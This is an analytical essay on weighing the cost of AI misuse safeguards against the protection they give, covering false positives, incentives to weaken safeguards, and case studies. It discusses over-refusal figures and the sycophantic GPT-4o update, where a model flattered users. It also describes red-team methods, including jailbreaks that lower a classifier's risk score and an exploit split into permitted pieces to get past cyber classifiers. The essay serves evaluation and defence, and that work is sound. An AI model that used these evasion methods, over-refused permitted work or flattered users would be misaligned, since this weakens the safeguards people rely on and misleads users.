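In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) estimate how safeguards change the number of successful attempts at misuse. Hired testers measure how long it takes to get dangerous answers past the safeguards. The developer adds that time to the effort an attack already requires and estimates how many would-be attackers would still try. This gives estimates of the risk without the AI system, with an unprotected system and with a protected one.

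Forecasts of biological risk show why the ledger needs all three. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3% as a baseline, 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if that happened but protective measures were in place. By these estimates, the measures would prevent 0.85 percentage points of risk, and the ledger should record that figure rather than the 0.1 points that AI would still add.

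The whole 0.85 points can't be attributed to AI safeguards either, because the measures included mandatory screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. The forecasts are also opinions, which can change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of such an outbreak after seeing results from a laboratory trial of AI help.

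### From attempts to effects

Counting blocked requests can't replace these estimates, because blocking a request doesn't always prevent harm. The attempt might have failed anyway, or the person might carry on with another model.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, March 2026) measured attempts and effects separately. The study gave two older open models control of a simulated bank account with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. The system blocked forbidden transfers in one condition and allowed them in another. On tasks that involved arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time when the system blocked them, but completed one only 41% of the time when the system allowed them.

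The gap suggests that counting blocks would have overstated the violations prevented by a factor of two, but this is uncertain because the two rates come from separate runs. The models had no randomness in their answers and saw the same information in both conditions, so they should have made the same first attempt, and the paper doesn't explain why the rates differ so much. Yu and colleagues conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions, but that can't explain the gap, since nothing enforced the limit in the condition that produced the 41%. A completed violation also wasn't necessarily a harm. In the paper's example, the agent was correcting an internal error of $2,000.

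On the invented service, suppose that half of the 450 stopped requests would have led to an attempt at harm, that a tenth of those attempts would have succeeded, and that four fifths of the successful attackers would have managed with another tool. The classifier then prevents

450 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4.5 harmful events a day

and each must be worth at least 310 / 4.5, or about 69 units, for the safeguard to break even. This is the same condition as 0.69 units per stopped request, but it is easier to check against real incidents. The count of blocks can also be too low. Someone who expects to be blocked may never try, and that prevented harm appears in no log.

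### Disputes over weighing the harms

Even with perfect estimates, people disagree about how to add them up, including whether harm from withholding help should count as much as harm from giving dangerous help. Wu and colleagues put both on the same severity scale, and a seizure is equally bad for a patient whether withheld help or dangerous help led to it. Gringras also argues that if developers penalize only harmful statements, models will learn to withhold too much help, much as doctors order unnecessary tests to avoid lawsuits.

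One argument for giving omissions less weight is that a refusal leaves people free to look elsewhere, while the victim of an attack never had a choice. Another is that a company that supplies working instructions for an attack shares responsibility for it in a way that a company that stays silent doesn't. The first point is correct, but the substitutes step already accounts for it, so an extra discount would count it twice. The second is a moral disagreement, which the ledger can show as a weight. If harm by omission counts half as much, the break-even point falls from 0.69 to 0.34 units. A block also isn't obviously an omission. A safeguard that stops an agent halfway through moving a database has done something, and it may leave the owner worse off than if the agent had never started.

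The second dispute is whether many small losses can outweigh a small chance of catastrophe. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI capabilities could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 expected deaths or about $100 billion a year. If a wrong block costs a user ten cents on average, a trillion wrong blocks a year would match that loss. A safeguard that prevented only 1% of the harm would break even at ten billion wrong blocks a year. The answer depends largely on the assumed size of the disaster, as it does with the intervention threshold.

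Societies regularly accept some deaths in exchange for small benefits to many people, for instance when they allow driving for pleasure. Some people still refuse to add minor annoyances and deaths together, because no number of annoyances seems to justify a single death. But before a catastrophe happens, its risk is also spread across many people. An expected 12,000 deaths a year among eight billion people is a yearly risk of about 1.5 in a million per person. The opponents' best answer is that an epidemic kills many people at once, overwhelms hospitals and can't be undone, whereas a company can correct an overcautious classifier next month. That supports giving catastrophes extra weight, but not unlimited weight, especially since some wrong blocks delay work on vaccines and other defences against the same catastrophe.

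The third dispute is about averages, which can hide differences between groups. The invented service blocks 1.56% of harmless requests overall. Suppose that security professionals send 1% of the harmless requests, or 995 a day, and that 500 of the 1,550 wrongly blocked requests are theirs. The service then blocks half of their harmless requests and about 1.1% of everyone else's. An average can hide differences between languages in the same way.

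Publishing only the average harm isn't enough, because the people who lose most may be those with the fewest alternatives. Those who favor the average can reply that any safeguard against cyberattacks will mostly affect people who work on cyberattacks, and that an analyst who divides users into enough groups will always find one that looks badly treated. Professionals may also have better substitutes than other users, such as verified access or their own models. These are good reasons to choose the groups in advance and to compare the harm that remains after people use substitutes, instead of comparing block rates.

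Breaking down an average can also weaken a complaint. Gringras found that, by the independent judge's scores, patients fared worse than doctors by an average of 0.22 points on a four-point scale of omission harm. About three quarters of that gap came from one of the five models, Llama 4, which gave doctors poor answers too. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the anxiety-drug example, the gap was only 0.06 points.

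## Whether cost figures push companies to weaken safeguards

A company that knows how much a safeguard reduces its product's value to users can lower that cost figure by building a more precise safeguard or by relaxing the existing one. Critics of cost measurement worry that companies will usually relax the safeguard, because that is quicker and the extra harm may not show up for years.

### The argument, premise by premise

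The argument starts from the fact that evidence about false positives arrives sooner than evidence about serious incidents. The hypothetical service makes 1,550 false positives a day, or about 65 an hour. If the operator moves the classifier to its narrow setting, that drops to about 25 an hour, which a grader can confirm the same day. Suppose the change also raises the rate of serious incidents from one every two years to one a year. The chance of a first year with no incident is 61% at the old rate and 37% at the new one. A year without a serious incident is therefore weak evidence that the change was safe, but it could easily reassure a team that wants to believe it was.

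The critics also assume that managers reward what they can measure. A team can show that it halved false positives, but it can rarely prove that an attack it stopped would have succeeded. Competition adds to the pressure because customers notice refusals and can switch to a rival, but they cannot see a classifier's recall. The critics conclude that companies will first cut the safeguards that most visibly reduce performance.

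The argument is strongest for rare and severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon. The benefits of safeguards against spam, fraud or abusive images are easy to measure, because reviewers confirm real cases every day. The competition premise would also hold without any cost figures, since customers notice refusals and most victims of an attack aren't customers of the company whose model the attacker used. Cost figures may therefore add less pressure than the critics suppose.

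The conclusion depends on the word "visible". A classifier's blocks appear in a log, whereas a loss caused by refusal training is hard to measure, as the comparisons with edited models showed. Consider two safeguards with these invented daily figures, in units:

| Safeguard | Measured cost | True cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 300 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Trained refusals | 50 | 400 | 200 |

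A manager who looks only at measured cost will remove the classifier, which makes things worse by 4,700 units a day. Retraining the model to stop the refusals would have improved things by 200. Part of the problem is that the company measured one cost well and the other badly.

### Multitask incentives and Goodhart's law

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a general version of this problem, in which a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

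Take an engineering team with two tasks. It can reduce false positives, which the company measures, or improve the detection of attacks, which the company can't measure. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the company of one more day's work on each. Let *s* be the number of days' work on detection that the team drops for each extra day on false positives. In the model, the best reward for the measured task is

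reward = (B₁ − s · B₂) / (1 + r · σ² · k)

The denominator accounts for risk: *r* is the workers' dislike of uncertain pay, σ² is the noise in the measure, and *k* is how much more reward it takes to get another day's work. If the measure has no noise, only the numerator matters. Suppose a day on false positives is worth 30 units and a day on detection is worth 100. A company that ignored detection would set the reward at 30. If *s* is 0.2, the best reward is only 10. If *s* is 0.5, it is −20, so the company shouldn't reward the team for reducing false positives at all. Holmström and Milgrom used this kind of result to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the work.

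The model can also be used to answer the critics. Sometimes one task helps the other, which makes *s* negative. For example, collecting better training examples can reduce both false positives and missed attacks. With *s* at −0.2, the best reward rises to 50. Whether rewarding low false positives is wise therefore depends on how the team is likely to achieve them.

Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the same thing could happen at the invented service if a manager ordered the team to cut false positives by at least 60%.

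| Option | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests stopped | Loss from false positives (units) | Total daily loss (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current setting | 450 | 1,550 | 310 | 5,310 |
| Narrow setting | 400 | 600 | 120 | 10,120 |
| More precise classifier | 450 | 500 | 100 | 5,100 |

The total loss again assumes that each missed harmful request adds 100 units. The narrow setting and the more precise classifier both meet the target, with nearly the same false-positive losses. But the narrow setting nearly doubles the total loss and takes an afternoon, while the more precise classifier might take months to build. A drop in false positives may have been a fair sign of better engineering before the target existed, but it is less reliable once the manager rewards it, because the team then has a reason to choose the quicker option.

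### A hidden safeguard with few false positives

In June 2026, concern about false positives helped shape a safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic restricted help with building frontier language models, including work on training infrastructure and AI chip design. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards.

The original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the day after the launch, said that this safeguard would be invisible to users. Fable 5 would give less effective help instead of falling back to another model. Anthropic listed three ways to do this: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or slightly adjusting its weights. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic,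 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The safeguard could affect some organisations far more than that average. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, the safeguard would affect 30% of those organisations' requests. Large AI developers probably send more traffic than the average customer, so the true share is probably lower, but it could still be far above 0.03%.

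After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) records the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let the company ship quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and programmers would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

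The episode supports part of the incentive argument, because a low false-positive rate and a fast launch influenced the design. However, there is no sign that Anthropic accepted weaker protection in exchange. It gave up users' ability to know that a safeguard had acted, a loss the false-positive rate doesn't include.

Hiding the safeguard would also have made its effect on performance nearly impossible for outsiders to check. A researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer would have recorded it as Fable 5's normal performance. The usual methods require knowing which requests a safeguard acted on, but no log entry or change of model would have identified them. Users would also have been unaware of false positives, so complaints would have stayed low whatever the true rate was.

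Later evidence casts some doubt on the need for secrecy. In September, Anthropic listed the visible version of this classifier among those with the lowest false-positive rates, so a visible safeguard for this purpose could evidently be precise too. The company may have needed the summer to reach that precision, which would fit its explanation that visible safeguards take longer.

### The government's part in the July redeployment

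On June 12, the day after the apology, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company pointed out that many users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

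The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that less capable models, including some from other developers, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code.

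Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Poireault (2026) also reports this acknowledged drawback in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

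Anthropic knew that the safeguard was already unpopular and made it stricter anyway, which is the opposite of what the incentive argument predicts. Its tests suggest that the extra protection was small, at least against the technique in the report, since an attacker could have used another model. The main benefit to Anthropic was that it could sell Fable 5 again.

In the invented service, sending every request to the fallback model loses 19,900 units a day, compared with 310 from ordinary false positives. An 18-day suspension, with customers using the weaker model, would therefore lose more than false positives do in three years. A company that thinks a lapse could lead to another suspension has good reason to accept a higher false-positive rate.

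Government pressure offsets commercial pressure unevenly, because officials respond to whatever they happen to hear about, which in this case was a technique that Anthropic considered minor. A safeguard against a danger that no one has demonstrated gets no such support. A company under both pressures could become too strict where it has been embarrassed and too lenient elsewhere.

Anthropic relaxed its cyber safeguards again by September, when it allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. The order of events is consistent with either a sensible correction of the July classifier or the return of commercial pressure.

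### OpenAI's monitoring and Geoffrey Irving's remark

OpenAI is another counterexample. In August 2026, it paused some of its frontier training and announced new safety monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI was adding the safeguard even as it reported a high overhead. Commenting on the plans, thezvi described the steps as expensive and more than "cheap talk" if OpenAI follows through, but doubted that the company understands the underlying problem.

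The 20% is extra computing that the company pays for, like the *k* in the formula for cost per request. Customers may never notice it, so it creates less competitive pressure than a refusal does. It also followed a serious failure, when it was unusually easy to argue for safety spending inside the company. A better test would be whether OpenAI keeps the monitoring at full strength after a year without incidents.

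Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, remarked in August 2026 that the company would accept more missed problems to get fewer false alarms. This was an informed opinion, and he gave no measured error rates. The 20% figure doesn't show whether he is right, because a company can run an expensive monitor and still set it to flag very little.

Raising a monitor's alert threshold doesn't necessarily reduce protection. Suppose a monitor raises 2,000 alerts a day, 20 of them real, and the staff can review only 200. If they pick at random, they find two real cases on average. If the company raises the threshold so that the monitor produces 200 alerts, 15 of them real, the monitor misses five more cases, but the staff find 15 instead of two. If the staff could review all 2,000 alerts, the same change would lose five cases. Judging the change therefore requires knowing what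 happens after an alert as well as the monitor's error rates.

### Favourable numbers and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-documented mistake of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, released on April 25, 2025. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

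OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the favourable results. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

This is close to the situation Holmström and Milgrom described. User approval was easy to measure, the harm of flattery was not, and both the training and the launch decision favoured approval. The case is only indirect evidence about safeguards, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to reduce a safeguard's effect on performance. It also gives no reason to measure less, because a sycophancy score would have let the launch meeting weigh the testers' doubt against the trial results. OpenAI responded by starting to build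 tests for sycophancy and letting behavioural concerns block a launch even when other metrics look good.

### Evidence from Facebook and Uber

Facebook offers a clearer case of a company weakening a safeguard because of its measured cost. In November 2020, *The New York Times* reported on an experiment in which the company trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world", then showed those posts to fewer people. The system worked, but people opened Facebook less often. Executives watched these visits closely, and according to an internal summary, the drop was the reason to try something else. The team then tested a version that demoted such posts less strongly. More of them stayed in people's feeds, visits didn't fall, and the company approved the weaker version.

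This case fits nearly every premise of the argument. The number of visits was available immediately, executives cared about it, and any benefit to society was diffuse. But visits are a poor measure of what users lose because of a safeguard, since someone who opens the app less often because it makes them less angry may be better off. A count of harmless posts that the system demoted by mistake would have been closer to a false-positive rate, and it might have led to a different decision.

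Facebook didn't always put usage first, even when the loss was visible. In January 2018, it announced that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had reduced time spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Mark Zuckerberg presented this as a deliberate choice in favour of users' well-being. The company could bear the loss at the time, and it may have expected to benefit in the long run.

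The Uber case had the worst outcome. On March 18, 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict her path correctly.

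The system detected the danger about 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's developers had worried that false alarms would cause sudden, unnecessary braking, so they had programmed the system to delay its emergency response for one second while it checked the hazard. A car going about 40 miles an hour travels about 18 metres in that time. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

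Reducing false alarms was a legitimate goal, since braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. The developers' mistake was relying instead on the person in the driver's seat to take over, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The delay would have looked much less dangerous in a test with an attentive driver, just as one of two overlapping safeguards looks unnecessary while the other works.

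The NTSB's account shows that developers can weaken a safeguard to avoid frequent small problems and misjudge the rare large one. It doesn't show that a false-alarm statistic or a rival's progress led Uber to add the delay. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and improved the software's detection. In Uber's simulation, the new version began to brake more than four seconds before the impact. Much of the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers had arisen because the system was bad at recognising pedestrians.

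### The case for measuring anyway

A company that doesn't measure false positives still hears about them from its angriest customers, its largest accounts and people with many followers, who aren't a representative sample of its users. It may fix a refusal that annoys a well-known programmer within days but not notice one that affects thousands of people writing in Thai. Complaints therefore push companies to weaken safeguards too, and without measurements a company can't show that a notorious mistake happens only once in 100,000 requests.

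Cost figures can also help protect a safeguard, because engineers can use them to find what to improve. The extra computing that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers needed would have been a strong argument for abandoning them, but the company instead built a successor that needed much less. Cunningham and colleagues reported more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the new system and concluded that it gave strong protection. Anthropic evidently didn't have to give up on security to reduce the computing, although a direct comparison would need the same attackers to spend the same time on both versions.

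The last argument is that people may stop using a safeguard that is too intrusive. Hugging Face's investigators and the developer who wrote as techtipsy both turned to open models when a commercial safeguard blocked them. Harmless users don't become dangerous by switching, so counting departures would exaggerate the lost protection. The loss is more direct for agents, because a user tired of interruptions may switch off the permission checks and leave the agent free to delete the wrong files.

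Suppose a permission check stops 90% of damaging commands. A stricter version stops 95%, but a share *u* of users turns it off. If those users' agents are as likely as anyone's to attempt something damaging, the stricter version stops

0.95 × (1 − u)

of all damaging commands. This is less than 90% as soon as *u* is above about 5.3%. A company that tracks how often users disable a check can find this point, and one that looks only at the check's recall will think that the stricter version is better. The calculation shouldn't be used to excuse every relaxation, however. It works only if the company has measured how many people leave or switch off the check, and frustrated users often threaten to leave without doing it.

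### Telling better precision from weaker protection

When a company announces fewer false positives, the most useful additional evidence is how the old and new safeguards handle the same harmful requests. In the example above, recall is 80% at the narrow setting and 90% for the more precise classifier. If testers ran each on a separate random sample of 200 harmful requests, that ten-point difference would be nearly three times its standard error. Detecting a drop from 90% to 89% at twice the standard error would take about 7,500 requests in each sample. Running both safeguards on the same requests usually reduces the number needed, but a test with a few hundred examples can still miss a decline that matters for a widely used product.

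The testers also have to label all the requests under the same policy. Suppose the old classifier stopped 1,000 requests in a sample. Of these, 600 were harmless under either policy, 100 were clearly harmful, and 300 were vulnerability searches that the old policy banned but the new one allows. The new classifier stops 360 of the 600 harmless requests, all 100 harmful ones and none of the searches. Under the new policy, false positives fall from 900 to 360, or by 60%. Under the old policy, they fall from 600 to 360, or by 40%, and the new classifier lets through 300 requests it was supposed to stop.

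The more permissive policy may be justified, depending on whether the searches give attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's June comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, but it covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

Even two classifiers with equal recall on ordinary harmful requests may not protect equally well. The safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers also catches many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a safeguard. Suppose clearly harmful requests get a risk score of at least 0.9, and a certain jailbreak lowers any score by 0.2. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 would both stop all of these requests without the jailbreak. With it, a request that would have scored 0.9 scores 0.7, and only the classifier with the lower threshold stops it. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 would reduce false positives and keep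 recall on a standard test at 100%, but it would let this jailbroken request through.

Testers can find this kind of loss only by attacking both versions with the same skill and effort. They also need to rate the severity of successful jailbreaks, which varies too much for a count to be enough. Anthropic has begun to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that rates how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A narrower classifier might be worthwhile even if it allows three more trivial jailbreaks, but not if it allows one that works for a whole class of attacks.

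None of these tests shows why a company made a change, and relaxing a safeguard for commercial reasons can still be the right decision. The incentive argument is about a pattern over many decisions, so the best evidence would be a company's full record of proposed changes, including the ones it rejected. If cost figures were distorting decisions, changes that reduced false positives would go ahead even when tests of recall or resistance to attack had poor results or were unfinished. A company that weighed both sides would reject some popular relaxations because of those results. Companies rarely publish rejected proposals, so outsiders mostly see the changes that were approved.

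## Reporting cost together with protection

When a company relaxes a safeguard, it usually announces how much less the safeguard interferes, and outsiders have to trust the company about how much protection remains. In August 2026, Anthropic explained in unusual detail how it had relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier, but the figure it highlighted was again the drop in interference.

### The August 2026 biology update

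Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere, and the company was still working on a more precise classifier. Waiting for that classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so the company knowingly accepted many false positives.

In an independent test by seconds0, the launch classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology, which is much closer to weapons work. It blocked none on maths, philosophy or econometrics. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped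 in the middle of a task.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company also checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research.

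"Generally" could mean 99.9% of such requests or 85% of them, and neither the main text of the announcement nor the launch page for Fable 5.1 gives a recall figure. On the launch page, Anthropic repeated the 85% drop in fallbacks but applied it only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That narrower claim allows for a smaller total drop. If a tenth of the launch fallbacks had concerned research that the classifier still blocks, and the rest had been elementary questions, an 85% drop in the elementary ones would have reduced the total by only about 77%.

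A classifier that blocks nearly every biology question misses very few openly harmful ones, so the update can hardly have raised recall on those and may have lowered it. If the update let through no harmful or dual-use questions, at least 85% of the fallbacks before the update in Anthropic's tests must have been for harmless questions.

But you can't tell from the 85% whether recall fell. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 old fallbacks were for harmful requests and the new classifier misses five of those. The total then drops by an additional half percentage point, which rounding hides.

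It also can't show how much the classifier itself improved. Anthropic describes two changes at once: the classifier got better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and its boundary moved so that it blocks less. A company can separate the two by adjusting the new classifier's threshold until it catches the same share of harmful requests as the old one, then comparing false positives. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

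| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 99% | 30% |
| Updated, as released | 95% | 4.5% |
| Updated, with a stricter threshold | 99% | 9% |

As released, the updated classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless questions than the old one. When it is set to catch the same share of harmful requests as the old one, it blocks 70% fewer. The other 15 percentage points come from missing four more of every hundred harmful requests. That may be a reasonable trade, but readers should be able to see that the company made it.

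The closest later evidence is in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals. In October 2026, the company reported that it had built an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons classifiers. It compared the system with people who had tried to break the classifiers for bounties between April and September. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations. It took one or two days, while the bounty efforts had taken weeks or months.

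This result compares attackers rather than classifiers, but it does show that manual tests had underestimated what an attacker could get. The bounty period includes the August update, so one of the three classifier generations may well be the updated one. If Anthropic published the scores for each generation separately, readers could see whether newer classifiers were easier to get past.

### What a sound report would contain

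A recall figure for biology would fill only one of the gaps. The table lists six rules for reports on safeguards and the failure each prevents.

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Compare costs at equal recall | A weaker classifier passes for a more precise one |
| Publish both error rates, each with its unit | A company quotes only the flattering rate, or readers mix sessions with requests |
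| State the uncertainty about rare failures | Readers take a clean test as proof of safety |
| Record every change of threshold, policy or exemption | Nobody can tell which version a figure describes |
| Report scores with and without safeguards | A weak model looks safe, or a blocked model looks weak |
| Let different people measure the cost and approve removals | A team decides on the strength of its own favourable numbers |

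Anthropic came closer to following the first two rules with Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. The system card reports that the classifiers saturated its recall test, meaning they flagged essentially all the harmful examples. It also gives their block rates on defensive work, which were lower than Fable 5's but higher than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5's safeguards block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1's, but they also missed some of the harmful attempts to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, so part of the difference comes from weaker protection. Opus 5 is a fairer comparison for Fable 5.1 because Anthropic mentions no such gap for it. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks, and that wider margin causes the extra false positives.

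Equal recall on ordinary requests doesn't guarantee equal resistance to jailbreaks, so Anthropic also tested the safeguards with an automated attacker. In each session, the attacker could make 400 calls to the guarded model, see when the safeguards blocked it, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5. Together with the block rates, this is fairly good evidence that the newer safeguards reduce performance less without protecting less, at least for attacks that the company still wants to stop.

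"False positive" also needs a definition, because the company decides what its classifier should block. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four categories. Anthropic blocks prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as a safety margin. It intends to allow benign uses, such as fixing known flaws. If Anthropic published a block rate for each category, readers who disagree with its policy could recalculate the performance cost using their own definition of a false positive.

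Recall figures need a stated unit, just as trigger rates do. Poireault reported a figure of over 99% for July's cyber classifier, but it covers a single jailbreak technique, so it can't be compared with the share of harmful examples that a classifier flags across many kinds of attack.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers send a classifier 3,000 harmful requests and it catches every one. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

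(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a miss put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a hypothetical service that receives 500 harmful requests a day would let one through every two days on average. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a miss.

The formula also requires the tests to be independent, and they often aren't. If the testers wrote 100 requests and reworded each one 30 times, the classifier may treat all the versions of a request alike. If it does, the 3,000 tests count as only about 100 independent tests, and the upper limit rises to 3%.

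Even independent tests have to resemble real misuse. Suppose 10% of real harmful requests are of a kind the test set leaves out, such as requests in a rare language, and the classifier misses half of these. Its real miss rate is then at least 5%, however many clean tests the company runs. Attackers also search for requests the classifier misses and reuse them, so a gap that makes up a tiny share of the test set can account for most of the successful attacks.

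In outside testing of Fable 5.1, the security company Gray Swan had an automated attacker try to get useful answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. If the questions were a random sample of what attackers want, the true rates could be as high as 3% for harmful questions and about 6% for dual-use ones. They weren't, so these limits are only a rough guide.

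Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known exploits. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split the task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes and worked examples. In four of those sessions, they produced a working exploit by using a weaker model for the critical steps. A recall test that scores one request at a time would show no misses here, because the classifier was right to allow each piece, so only a test of whole tasks could have revealed the method. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, in which case the extra danger is small.

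### Recording changes and exemptions

seconds0 warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so a published rate describes one configuration on one date. A useful record would give the date of each change, the old and new thresholds and rules, the fallback model, both error rates before and after, and the person who approved it. Where safeguards overlap, it would also name the method, such as Shapley shares, that the company used to divide the cost.

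The record has to include exemptions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through outside vendors. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so the classifiers' recall on this traffic was zero, regardless of their recall in tests.

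Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the test conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. If those 30 came from the 378, then by the rule of three, up to about a tenth of the 378 could still involve misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it now sees a higher chance of other, similar problems that it doesn't know about. It also corrected its February risk report, which had overlooked these platforms.

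A good record is less useful if one team controls all of it. A team that wants to remove a safeguard, perhaps because its managers reward fewer false positives, could choose the harmless test questions, the grader and the unit of measurement, then approve the removal based on its own results. A safety team that is held responsible only for incidents may instead play down the cost. It is safer for one group to measure the cost, another to measure the protection, and someone responsible for both to decide. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, can order an outside review of its risk reports. The Next Web notes that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report.

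### Scores before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argued for testing models both before and after safety measures are applied, because some decisions require both results. In their chemistry study, o1 refused dangerous requests about as reliably as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro but scored much higher than either on the knowledge questions (Gemini scored only 45%). If someone broke the safeguards or stole the models, o1 would be the most dangerous of the three. GPT-4o scored about as high as o1 on the knowledge questions and complied with half of the dangerous requests, which made it the most worrying of the four.

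Researchers at the safety organization FAR AI found in July 2025 that most companies published only one of the two kinds of test, or neither. They recommended that companies publish both, along with tests of how well safeguards resist attack, and that government institutes get access to models without safeguards so they can check the results.

They were concerned with dangerous knowledge, but the same pair of tests on harmless tasks gives the performance cost. A full report would therefore have four scores. Anthropic's documents for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 supply most of them:

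| Task | Mythos 5.1, looser safeguards or none | Fable 5.1, full safeguards |
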